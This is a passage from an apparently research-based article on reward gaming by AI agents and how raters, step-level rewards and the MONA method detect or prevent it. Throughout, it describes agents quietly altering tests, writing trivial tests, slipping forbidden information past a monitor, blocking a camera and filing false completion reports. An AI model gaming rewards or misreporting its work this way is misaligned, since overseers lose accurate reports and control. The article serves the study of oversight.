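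|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marks a test as flaky | Approves, since the test does sometimes pass | Approves for the same reason | Could see one ignored failure |
| 2. Loosens a tolerance | Approves, or asks why five cents | Approves, or asks why five cents | Sees nothing |
| 3. Regenerates an expected invoice | Approves if there was a redesign | Starts to wonder when the repairs will begin | Sees nothing |
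| 4. Replaces the exchange-rate service | Approves a common practice | Asks what the agent has fixed so far | Sees nothing |
| 5. Restricts a test to Windows | Approves unless they check where the suite runs | Probably rejects | Could see one skipped test |
| 6. Moves a slow test to the night | Approves | Rejects | Could notice that one test is missing |

The final report shows 197 passed, one ignored and one skipped, whereas an honest repair would give 200 passed. The rater with the report has a better chance of detecting the gaming than the rater without history, provided they read beyond the line reporting no failures. But three of the six changes don't show up in the report, so an agent that made only those kinds of changes would still get 200 passed.

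The rater who sees the earlier steps might still approve the sixth change if the form covers only that change. A question such as "Has the agent repaired any of the bugs so far?" would take a few seconds to answer at each step and would remove much of the difficulty.

### What a reward on single steps can't express

The difficulty for a rater who cannot see the history has an exact mathematical counterpart. Suppose a customer returns a broken kettle, and the shop owes them either a replacement or a refund. The agent decides on the replacement in one step and the refund in another. It should send exactly one, since sending both gives the customer too much and sending neither cheats them.

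Let $a$ be the extra reward for sending the replacement compared with not sending it, and $b$ the extra reward for the refund. Relative to a run that does neither, the totals are:

| What the agent does | Total reward | What the shop wants |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0$ | Wrong |
| Replacement only | $a$ | Right |
| Refund only | $b$ | Right |
| Both | $a + b$ | Wrong |

A replacement alone and a refund alone must each score higher than doing neither, so $a$ and $b$ must both be positive. But then $a + b$ is larger than either, so the agent gets the highest total reward by giving both, whatever positive values they take. A rater who approves replacements and refunds whenever they come up therefore trains the agent to refund the customer and also send a new kettle.

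Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved a general version in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A Markov reward depends on the current situation, the action and the next situation, but not on what happened earlier. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, and a ranking of runs. For each, they showed that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

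One example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the situation consists only of the agent's position. Always going left and always going up are both acceptable. If both earn the highest possible total, then going left from one square and up from another must earn it too, even though that breaks the rule.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states the exact condition for behaviours that are all equally best. There must be a function $o(s)$ that gives a set of good actions for each situation $s$, and a behaviour must be optimal exactly when it always picks from that set:

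$$\pi \text{ is optimal} \iff \text{every action } \pi \text{ can take in } s \text{ belongs to } o(s), \text{ for every } s$$

If such a function exists, a reward of 0 for actions in the set and −1 for all others is sufficient. Conversely, each action has the same value under every optimal behaviour, so the best actions in each situation form the set. A rule that allows an action in one situation only if the agent took a particular action in another breaks the condition, unless the situation includes a record of what the agent did.

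Rules that only limit how often something happens are less of a problem for step-level rewards. Abel and colleagues give an example with two choices where three of the four combinations are acceptable and one is bad. No Markov reward makes the three equally good and the fourth worse, but a small penalty on the same action in both situations ranks the bad combination last. Developers could likewise give a small penalty for every change to a test. Six changes would then receive the largest total penalty, but an agent that corrected a real mistake in a test would also be penalized.

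Inexpressible tasks also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, usually with four situations and three actions, and used an algorithm to check whether any Markov reward fitted each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the share of these sets grew as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. The results assume a finite environment, deterministic behaviour, and an agent that maximises its total reward perfectly.

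The theorem applies only to rewards that ignore history. If the state records the agent's last direction, a reward can express "always move in the same direction". Recording whether the replacement has gone out fixes the kettle example, because the reward can then penalize the refund. Developers could also score each step using the whole history, as the iStar method does, but with ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ possible histories, so almost every history a reward model scores will be new.

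### Learning what to remember

A reward model can get around this by learning a short summary of the history. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, trained such models from one number per run, the run's total score. The model adds up step rewards as usual, but each reward also depends on a hidden state $h$ that the model updates as it reads:

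$$G = \sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

Here $G$ is the predicted total, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and action at step $t$, and $\delta$ is the rule for updating the summary. For the billing program, $h$ could be the number of tests changed since the last repair, and the reward for changing another test could fall as $h$ rises.

In one task from Early and colleagues, an agent moves around a square area and earns reward for being in a treasure zone, but only if it has already collected a key. The state records only the agent's position, not whether it has the key. A model that scored every step independently predicted total reward with a mean squared error of 7.8, while the best of three models with memory reached 0.36 but was poor at dividing the total among the steps. A version that combined the memory with the current step gave better step rewards,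 and its error on the totals was 0.39. Agents trained on its rewards came closest to the performance of agents given the true reward and the hidden information.

Performance fell gradually as Early and colleagues swapped more labels between runs. On almost every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before their preferred model did as badly as the memoryless model did with perfect labels.

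A program generated all the labels, and the tasks required remembering at most two numbers. Nobody knows in advance what a reward model for a coding agent should remember, and it can learn from run labels only what the labelers noticed. If labelers are satisfied with a clean test report, their labels won't teach the model to count changes to the tests.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have had one group of people rate the individual steps of agent runs and another group rate the same runs as a whole, then compared how much gaming each group caught. The closest is the smaller mathematics experiment by Lightman and colleagues, but it used a model instead of human raters and didn't measure gaming.

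Existing collections of human judgements on agents contain either step-level or episode-level feedback. Fan and colleagues list AgentRewardBench, a benchmark of about 1,300 web-agent runs in which experts judged each run as a whole against a rubric. Their own benchmark has human step labels, but for different runs on different tasks. Comparing the two can't separate the effect of the form of feedback from the effect of the tasks, and neither was built around runs known to be gamed.

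## What comparing whole runs catches and misses

Run-level feedback also misses some problems. The evidence for this comes from studies in which people or models judged finished runs. Most of those studies measured whether the judges could tell success from failure, not whether they noticed gaming.

### What the whole run shows

A rater who reviews a finished run can see its outcome. If a support agent gets around its $50 refund limit by issuing four separate refunds, each one looks proper on its own, but the customer's account shows $200 in refunds. The rater can also see whether the agent did anything nobody asked for.

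For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts review 1,302 runs by agents that use websites. The experts read the screenshots, actions and reasoning of each run and judged whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated a cycle of actions without making progress. An agent that buys several products when the user wanted one can achieve the goal and still be marked down for unnecessary actions. A second expert reviewed one agent's runs on one of the five test sets, and the two experts agreed about success in 89.3% of cases.

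The test sets' automatic checking programs accepted only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. Lù and colleagues point out that a fixed rule may not cover every valid solution, such as a different listing that also meets the user's request. About one in six of the runs the programs did accept had failed, according to the experts. Accepting a failed run does more damage in training than rejecting a successful one, because the agent earns reward for the failure.

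Success labels also hide bad actions an agent takes along the way. Sun and colleagues had annotators rate whether each action in a successful run served the task. Of 440 successful runs, 59 contained minor actions outside the task, such as briefly archiving an email. In one more run, the agent did something serious enough that the researchers removed it from the ratings as a safety concern.

Once a run is finished, reviewers can also check which steps the result depended on. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, prepared training examples for coding agents by taking successful runs and deleting actions the final program didn't need, such as repeated tests and edits that the agent later overwrote. This identifies the steps that produced the result, whether or not they were legitimate. Applied to the billing program, with a clean test suite as the result, it would keep all six test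 changes. Han and colleagues also score agents against a rubric during training, but those scores come from a model judging intermediate steps, so they are not evidence about people judging whole runs.

### Raters who skim

People can miss details even in very short runs. In a pilot study for *FARPLS* (Lyu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), twelve people each compared 36 pairs of videos of a simulated robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin, in sessions that averaged 15 minutes. One participant didn't notice the can hitting the table, and another called the work "incredibly tedious".

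Lyu and colleagues then built an interface to help raters see what mattered. It had buttons that jumped to collisions and other key moments, and charts of each run's most unusual feature. It also set the order of the pairs, displayed praise to consistent raters and suggested a break to inconsistent ones. In the main study, 21 people used this interface and another 21 used a plain one. Each person judged 105 different pairs, ten of them twice.

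| | Plain interface | Interface with aids |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |
| "The system helps me identify important features" (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| "I may overlook important details" (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in own labels (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 5.3 |

The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. Raters with the aids felt better supported but were roughly as worried about missing something as raters with the plain interface. Raters with the plain interface were less consistent but not significantly less confident, so confidence is a poor guide to which labels to trust.

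The study is weaker evidence that the aids helped people see more. Its two objective measures were consistency and time, and a rater who overlooks the same collision twice is still consistent. The study also introduced the aids together with the reminders and the new ordering, so any of these could have caused the improvement. And the designers knew in advance which features mattered, such as collisions and speed, but nobody knows this for an agent that might be gaming in a new way.

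Skimming makes gaming especially hard to catch when the evidence is spread out. Suppose the six test changes are scattered through a run of 60 steps, and a rater has to see at least three of them to become suspicious. A rater who reads 30 steps chosen at random will see three or more in 66% of cases, but one who reads 15 will do so in only 16%. If a single flagrant step were enough to reveal the gaming, the same cut in reading would lower the chance of seeing it only from 50% to 25%.

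In the annotations by Sun and colleagues, three students judged each run as a whole, and all three agreed on 75% of runs. If they made mistakes independently and at the same rate, each would misjudge about 9% of runs, and all three would be wrong together on about one run in the whole set.

More mistakes than that got through the earlier checks. When the researchers assembled a set of hard cases, senior reviewers re-examined 373 runs, mostly ones the students had disagreed about, and found 18 labels that were still wrong. The students' mistakes were therefore probably not independent, since a run that misleads one reader tends to mislead the next.

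Some disagreements were unrelated to difficulty, which suggests that a student had made a careless mistake. Failed runs were also much longer than successful ones, so the runs that most needed careful reading took the longest to read.

Model judges also do worse on long runs. Sun and colleagues pooled the verdicts of eight model judges on OSWorld, a separate set of desktop tasks. For runs of more than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the rate of false acceptances rose from 20% to 37%. The judges saw only the last five screenshots, which often aren't enough to confirm that a long task is complete, though they had the rest of the record as text.

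### Judging the report instead of the work

An agent's closing message is the easiest part of a run to read, but it may be false. Sun and colleagues strictly forbade their human annotators from relying on it. Annotators had to mark a run as a failure if the agent did not obtain or confirm its answer in the environment, even if the answer was right.

They then gave the same rule to 27 model judges. Each judge received the agent's thoughts and actions and the last five screenshots, then classified the run as a success or a failure. The table compares six of the judges with the human verdicts on the full set of 1,019 runs and on the 284 hard cases, 70% of which were failures.

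| Judge | Successes accepted, full set | Failures caught, full set | Successes accepted, hard cases | Failures caught, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 79.8% | 86.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

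Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall accuracy, with 89.7% on the full set and 69.7% on the hard cases. A judge that rejected every run would do equally well on the hard cases. Because those cases were chosen for their difficulty, they overstate how often a judge would be wrong in ordinary use. But a gamed run is more likely to resemble a hard case than an average failure.

In two thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task. In one run, the agent never executed a required command, but its account of the work convinced several judges. In another, the agent entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the data on the screen were nonzero.

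Sun and colleagues blame the agent's narrative. When they removed the text of its thoughts and actions, 22.7% of the verdicts changed, compared with only 5% to 7% when they changed which screenshots the judges saw. The text clearly affects the verdicts, but this doesn't prove that false claims mislead the judges. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points without the text, so most of it was useful. Removing only the agent's thoughts lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. A more direct test would change only the closing message.

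Adding more model judges helped very little because the judges tended to fail on the same runs. A majority vote of the three best was about one point more accurate than the best alone. For 99% of the runs, at least one judge in the pool was right, but a vote can't identify which one.

Lù and colleagues found that showing a judge the end of a run can make it worse at noticing what happened earlier. GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, flagged 59.1% of the runs that experts had marked as repetitive when it saw only the agent's reasoning and actions, but only 16.8% when it also saw the final screen and the structure of the final page. With the extra information, fewer of its flags were false (7.5% instead of 21.9%), and the share of its success verdicts that were correct rose by less than two percentage points.

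The same judge was almost useless for detecting side effects. At its most sensitive, it flagged 76.4% of the runs in which experts had found side effects by reading the run, but only 7.2% of its flags were right. These percentages are consistent with 72 runs having side effects. If the judge was tested on the 1,106 runs that Lù and colleagues set aside for testing, about 6.5% of them had side effects, so random flags would have been right nearly as often.

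Step-level judges can also accept false reports as true. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that had to draw a map with a 5.5-kilometre danger zone in pink. The agent reported that it had drawn the zone and saved the map. The saved map had no danger zone, yet an existing process reward model marked the step correct. Qiu and colleagues trained a judge that can run its own code to inspect what the agent has produced.

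### Two runs gamed the same way

When both runs in a pair are gamed, a rater who must prefer one can't report that both are unacceptable, as they could by judging each run separately. In the logistic preference model, whatever the two runs have in common cancels out, so the reward model learns nothing about the shared gaming.

Only pairs with one gamed run and one honest run can teach the reward model that gaming is bad. If a share $p$ of the agent's runs are gamed and developers pair runs at random, the share of such pairs is $2p(1-p)$.

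| Gamed runs | Pairs with one gamed and one honest run | Pairs with two gamed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 18% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 18% | 81% |
| 99% | 2% | 98% |

The useful pairs, which contain one gamed run and one that isn't, are most common when half the runs are gamed. If training continues to reward gaming, these pairs become rare when developers need them most. Reinforcement learning that scores each attempt against its group's average has the same problem, because a gamed attempt is at no disadvantage when every attempt in the group is gamed.

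Pairs of gamed runs can also make the problem worse. Suppose one attempt at the billing program changes five tests and leaves the sixth failing, and another changes all six. A rater who goes by the test report prefers the second, and training then reinforces the more complete gaming. Developers can reduce this risk by letting raters reject both runs, or by including a run they know is honest in the comparison.

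In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested whether reading runs together helps model judges find gaming. Their dataset, TRACE, has 517 coding conversations, 268 with gaming and 249 without, averaging 26 messages each. In one, the user wants faster code and the agent changes a timeout instead of improving the program. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, with instructions to let the gaming emerge gradually. Three software engineers then reviewed them separately and accepted about 81%. The engineers agreed well on whether a conversation contained gaming, with a kappa of 0.78.

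The judges read the conversations one at a time or in groups of up to ten. The best judge, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 45% on single conversations and 63% on groups. Judges also did better when a group contained more honest conversations, which they could contrast with the gamed ones. This is the most direct evidence on the concern about pairs, since it suggests gaming is harder to recognise when most runs are gamed.

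Deshpande and colleagues describe the 63% as the share of gaming detected, but their score is a macro $F_1$, which also penalises false alarms. It combines precision and recall for gamed conversations, does the same for honest ones, and averages the two results. With equal numbers of each, a judge that guessed at random would score about 50%, so the 45% is worse than guessing and the 63% is only moderately better.

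The collection is also artificial. One model wrote both the gamed and the honest conversations, and it wrote the honest ones as counterparts to particular kinds of gaming. A judge reading ten of them might notice differences in how the model writes the two kinds, which would not exist between real runs. The experiment with groups involved only models, and people might gain less from reading ten runs at once because that is a lot to keep in mind.

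Reading more than two runs together is also useful, because some gaming is visible only across many runs. One example is Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits, which a rater has some chance of noticing when reading ten of those conversations together.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Even when a rater correctly prefers an honest run to a gamed one, the preference doesn't identify the reason. The two runs differ in many ways, and the reward model can fit the rater's choices using any feature that usually accompanies honesty.

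Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of runs, one gamed and one honest, and always choose the honest one. In 90 of the pairs, the honest run has the longer closing message because the agent had real repairs to describe. A reward model that prefers longer messages would predict those 90 choices correctly. Only the other ten pairs are evidence against it, and a few careless ratings among them would make it hard to tell whether raters preferred honest runs or longer messages. An agent trained on this reward model would learn to write longer messages.

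Successful runs differ from failed ones in many ways that have little to do with how the agent succeeded. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) had three models attempt each of many tasks 50 times and converted every action and response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They trained simple classifiers to predict which attempts had succeeded. One classifier averaged the numbers for all the steps in an attempt, ignoring their order, and compared the result with the averages for successful and failed attempts. It ranked a random success above a random failure 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of task, where guessing would give 50%.

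A reward model could therefore match most human verdicts on success while ignoring the order of the agent's actions. But order can matter for detecting gaming. An agent that runs the failing test, repairs the program and then updates the test's expected output has done nothing wrong. If it updates the expected output first, the test can no longer show whether the repair works.

Gill and colleagues had to guard against this kind of shortcut in their data. In one set of tasks, agents diagnosed patients with the help of tools, but they could often reach the right diagnosis from the model's existing knowledge. A classifier could then predict success without considering how the agent had worked, so the researchers kept only the tasks on which agents did worse without tools. Under the rule that Sun and colleagues gave their annotators, a diagnosis from memory would count as a failure, but a reward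 model trained on diagnoses alone could not learn this rule.

They also used their predictions in training. When their model was confident that a customer-service run would succeed or fail, the system stopped the run and used the prediction as its reward. This cut the computation needed for training by up to 47.3%, and the agent's success rate stayed within one standard deviation of the usual method's. But the method rewards an agent for resembling past successes before it has finished the work, so with longer training the agent might learn to resemble them without succeeding.

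Developers can ask raters for reasons as well as verdicts. In Sun and colleagues' study, the annotators' written reasons gave the senior reviewers something specific to discuss. For their reward models, the researchers used reasons written by model judges. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 96,600 examples of a verdict with its reasoning, and then on about 3,100 runs that it tended to misjudge, most of them failures that looked like successes. Its accuracy on the hard cases rose from 39.4% to 60.2%. The researchers report that the second stage made the model accept fewer failed runs and reject more successful ones, and hardly changed its overall error rate.

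A reward model may also be unable to represent the rater's reason. Suppose raters compare two pairs of runs by the support agent. In the first pair, a customer is owed $50, and the raters rightly prefer a run that refunds the money to one that does nothing. In the second, a customer is owed $200, and they rightly prefer a run that asks a manager to one that sends four $50 refunds.

Suppose the reward model scores each refund $r$, asking a manager $m$, and doing nothing 0, whatever happened earlier in the run. The first choice requires $r > 0$ and the second requires $m > 4r$. Setting $r = 1$ and $m = 5$ satisfies both, so the model's scores match the raters' choices on every pair they have seen. But asking a manager then also scores higher than refunding a customer who is owed $50, so an agent trained on these scores would take every small refund to a manager.

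## Training one step at a time

Raters can miss gaming whether they judge single steps or whole runs. Training on the same labels can then reward the undetected gaming or give it no advantage, depending on whether a step gets credit for what happens after it.

### Three uses of the same labels

Suppose that developers can't check an agent's programs themselves, so the agent writes ten tests for each problem before it writes the program. A rater scores the tests between 0 and 1, and the program's score is the share of the tests that it passes. If the agent writes thorough tests, the rater gives them 0.9 and the program passes 60% of them. If it writes trivial tests, the rater finds them correct but thin and gives them 0.7, and the program passes them all without solving the problem. With these invented numbers, training can credit the test-writing step in three ways:

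| What counts towards the test-writing step | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| The run's final score | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| The step's own score plus all later scores | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.7 |
| The step's own score only | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Training on run-level feedback favours the trivial tests. Training also favours them when the developers label every step and add up the scores, even though the rater preferred the thorough tests. It favours the thorough tests only if it uses the step's own score alone.

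If training adds up the scores, the rater has to mark trivial tests down by more than 0.4 to make them a bad choice, because they raise the later score by 0.4. To do that, the rater has to work out what the tests make possible and how much the agent gains from it. If only the step's own score counts, any lower mark is enough, and the rater doesn't need to know what the tests were for.

Labels that flag bad steps can make gaming harder to detect if later rewards still count towards earlier steps. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that learns it can make money by emailing malicious software. A scanner detects the code, and the developers add the scanner's result to the reward. If earlier steps are also rewarded for later profits, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Otherwise, compressing the code gains the agent nothing, because the overseer has no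 reason to approve of it. The researchers compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

### How MONA works

The method that Farquhar and colleagues propose is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. At step $i$, the agent learns to choose the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

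Here $s_i$ is the agent's situation, $r^I$ is the immediate reward from the task, and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the run. The immediate reward is often zero until the task is finished. Ordinary reinforcement learning also adds the rewards of later steps. This formula leaves them out, so any planning that training encourages has to come from the overseer's estimate. In practice, the researchers cut each run into one-step episodes, add the approval if the reward doesn't already include it, and train as usual.

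Developers who train a chatbot on ratings of single replies already use a similarly short horizon. Uesato and colleagues did so in mathematics, as did Knox and Stone in their work on agents that repeat loops to collect reward. MONA uses the same short horizon to prevent reward gaming that the overseer can't detect.

Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents had a similar goal, and Farquhar and colleagues present their approval score as a formal, testable version of it. They also discuss decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020 to remove agents' incentives to tamper with the mechanism that produces their reward. Like MONA, it guides how an agent influences the future with a signal other than the agent's own later reward, but Farquhar and colleagues think it requires stronger assumptions.

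A diagram with arrows from each thing to whatever it affects can show what a short horizon changes. An action affects the agent's situation, and each situation affects both the next one and the reward the agent receives there. The agent has a control incentive on part of the diagram if it could score higher by controlling that part directly. By a criterion from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, this is true exactly when arrows lead from the action, through that part, to a score that training maximises.

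Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on every later reward. Arrows lead from the action at step 3 through the situations at steps 4 and 5 to the reward at step 6, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. MONA trains the action at step 3 to maximise only the two scores for that step. The action still affects the reward at step 6, but that reward doesn't count towards its training. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent therefore has a control incentive on its immediate situation and the two scores for the current step, and on nothing later.

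The theorem assumes that later situations do not affect the approval for the current step. If the overseer waits to see how things turn out before giving approval, this assumption fails and the incentive returns. The agent also keeps an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by convincing a rater that an action will turn out well.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in two language-model settings (using Gemini 1.5 Flash) and in a small simulated grid. In the language-model settings, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same step labels. They differed only in whether the score for the second step also counted towards the first.

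#### Writing tests

In the first setting, the agent wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then the program. Another language model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. They believe this subtly changed what the agent tried during training.

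With ordinary training, the agent learned to submit trivial tests. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it submitted a program that returned its input unchanged and ten copies of the same test, which used a list already in order. Later in training, it usually wrote programs that returned a constant, which scored well on its own tests and badly on hidden ones. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests and higher on the hidden ones. It also tried gaming its tests during training, but did not learn to do it.

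The ratings had little chance of stopping the ordinary agent, because they counted for only a tenth as much as the program's score. Even if the rater had given trivial tests 0 and thorough tests 1, the difference would have been 0.1, which a slightly higher pass rate could offset. The length penalty probably encouraged the gaming too. Returning the list unsorted takes eight fewer characters than sorting it, which reduces the penalty by 0.016 points. Lindner, one of the researchers, explained in an interview with Filan (2025) that they used the penalty to stop programs from listing the expected answer to each test, so a remedy for gaming in one step slightly raised the reward for gaming over two steps.

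#### Deciding on loans

In the second setting, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. It was not supposed to consider nationality, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at it. Farquhar and colleagues generated the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

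The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, which should have been impossible without using nationality, and it passed the information on without the monitor detecting it. The average penalty was below 0.002 out of 1 for both agents. To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the same answer as correct. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

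They also gave the ordinary agent's summaries to a separate model that had not been trained on the task. Early in training, that model did almost as well with the summaries as the agent did, so the gaming needed little coordination between the two steps. Later the agent did clearly better, which suggests its summaries and decisions had adapted to each other. Only the later behaviour clearly fits the definition of multi-step gaming.

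#### Blocking a camera

In the third setting, an agent on a small grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in, but the agent could push in both if it first blocked the camera with one of them. Each box earned a reward of 1, and each step subtracted 0.01. Runs lasted at most 50 steps, so the step penalties could never total more than 0.5, and pushing in the second box always increased the total reward.

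Here the researchers derived the approval from a policy that pushed in one box as intended, and added random noise to imitate a less accurate overseer. They then calculated the agent's best behaviour for different optimisation horizons. With a one-step horizon, the agent never learned to block the camera, and it usually completed the task if the approval was accurate. With noisy approval, it needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. Some intermediate horizons gave good results even with a lot of noise.

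In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before tampering appeared. Developers of real agents won't know in advance how many steps a scheme takes, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

#### How far the results go

The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, the grid was tiny, and no person rated any step. Farquhar and colleagues also tried an auction game between two language-model agents. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at low prices. The agents tried such arrangements but ended up bidding like agents trained with MONA, so the game couldn't show whether MONA prevents gaming. The researchers published the code for the grid, but parts of their language-model training are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat those experiments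 exactly.

### Preventing gaming without detecting it

The case for MONA rests on three premises:

1. Training adjusts each step only on that step's own score.
2. That score doesn't depend on what happens later.
3. A step that prepares for gaming earns no more approval than an honest one.

If all three hold, training gives the preparatory step no advantage, and the rater doesn't have to recognise what it prepares for. The loan experiment is the best evidence for this. The monitor penalised neither agent, so the labels were the same whether or not a summary passed on nationality. The agents behaved differently because the reward for the decision counted towards the summary for only one of them.

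The test-writing experiment is weaker evidence because the rater may have partly detected the gaming. Filan asked Lindner why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests, since they were correct and easy to write. Lindner answered that the agent did not tend to write them at first, and that a rater that scored only correctness would give it no reason to start. But he thought the main reason was that the rater gave fuller tests higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner considers the rater realistic, because a person would also find it odd to see the same test ten times.

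When the preparatory step and the honest step earn equal approval, training pushes the agent neither towards gaming nor away from it, so the result depends on what the agent already tends to do.

### Habits, accidents and large steps

An agent trained on a separate score for each step can still game the task over several steps, because the same model produces every step and brings habits from its earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that if developers have given the model a stable character, it may game the task in ways that this training never rewarded.

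MONA can remove such a habit in some conditions. In the grid, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA taught it the intended behaviour in about as many training updates as it needed to learn that behaviour from scratch. However, the approval in that test came from a policy that behaved exactly as intended, so blocking the camera received a lower score. Approval from a rater who saw nothing wrong with blocking the camera would not have removed the habit.

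An agent can also end up gaming by accident, when a step that earns approval for ordinary reasons happens to prepare for it. Developers could choose a compromise horizon, crediting each step with the rewards of the next few steps and an approval for wherever the agent ends up, but accidental gaming makes the effects of this choice hard to reason about. A longer horizon generally helps an agent plan and gives it more opportunity for gaming, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

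MONA also doesn't prevent gaming within a single step. In the test-writing setting, both agents sometimes wrote programs that just listed the expected output for each test. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. Lindner prefers small steps because an agent has fewer ways to mislead a rater in one step than in ten. But reading more steps takes more of the rater's time, and someone has to choose the step size before knowing what the agent might do.

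### Approval that depends on outcomes

Developers might want to improve an overseer's estimate by checking what a step leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan setting. A separate, frozen model made a loan decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision became the summary's approval. Training still had a horizon of one step, but the agent again learned to pass nationality on, because doing so now raised the summary's score.

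The researchers list ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The right-hand column gives the main weakness of each.

| How the overseer judges a step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | The agent is limited to plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts whether it will help the agent finish, without seeing what the agent does next | The overseer can misjudge how useful the step is |
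| Relies on a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a high score and not mention that gaming produces it |
| Finishes the task from that point and uses the resulting score | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing the gaming |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and scores the result | Gaming that works in the simulator earns approval |
| Watches the real run and uses its final reward | Training is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

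MONA requires raters to judge steps in foresight, which is a problem for many existing step labels. The raters for PRM800K knew the final answer, and the annotators for *AgentProcessBench* worked on finished runs. If a rater sees that the billing program's test suite ends without failures, the first change to a test may look better than it would have at the time. That change then earns approval for what it led to, even if the developers train with a horizon of one step. The engineers in the study of simulated social events did judge in foresight, but that study did not test for gaming.

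Hindsight can still help a rater to detect gaming such as the six test changes, but it weakens the protection that works without detection.

According to Farquhar and colleagues, Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 to reduce flattery by showing overseers a simulated outcome of an AI's action before they judge it. Flattery takes only one step, so a short horizon can't prevent it. Suppose the support agent tells a customer that a refund will arrive tomorrow when it will take two weeks. The customer would rate the reply highly at the time, but not two weeks later.

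Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight for future systems with superhuman abilities, and would use other methods against gaming within a single step. Their loan experiment with the frozen model shows how simulated outcomes can bring multi-step gaming back, but it involved no human judges. Hindsight is safer when the agent can't influence how the outcome looks. The customer's bank statement in the refund example is therefore good evidence, while the test report for the billing program is poor evidence because the agent had changed the tests.

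### Approval that foresees the reward but not the route

An overseer who doesn't see outcomes still has to imagine them, and Ngo based an objection on this in "Arguments against myopic training" (2020). Filan retells the example of an AI that writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest of the book. The imagined book contains propaganda for AI, but the overseer either finds it persuasive or doesn't recognise it and expects the book to sell well, so they approve the first paragraph. The AI earns approval for starting a plan to manipulate its reader, even though it is trained on only one paragraph at a time.

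Lindner accepted that behaviour like this could score highest under MONA, but he thought training was unlikely to find it because the AI would already have to be planning such manipulation. Filan gave an example that needs no such planning. An AI that makes chemicals happens to produce one that is mildly toxic and makes people feel good. A rater imagines trying it, predicts a favourable rating, and approves the work now. Each slightly more toxic version then earns slightly more approval. Lindner agreed that gaming could develop this way, but said prediction still has an advantage, because a person who reads in a forecast that they will take a drug and then approve of it can be more sceptical than a person who has already taken it.

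In their discussion, the danger depends on how much the rater foresees:

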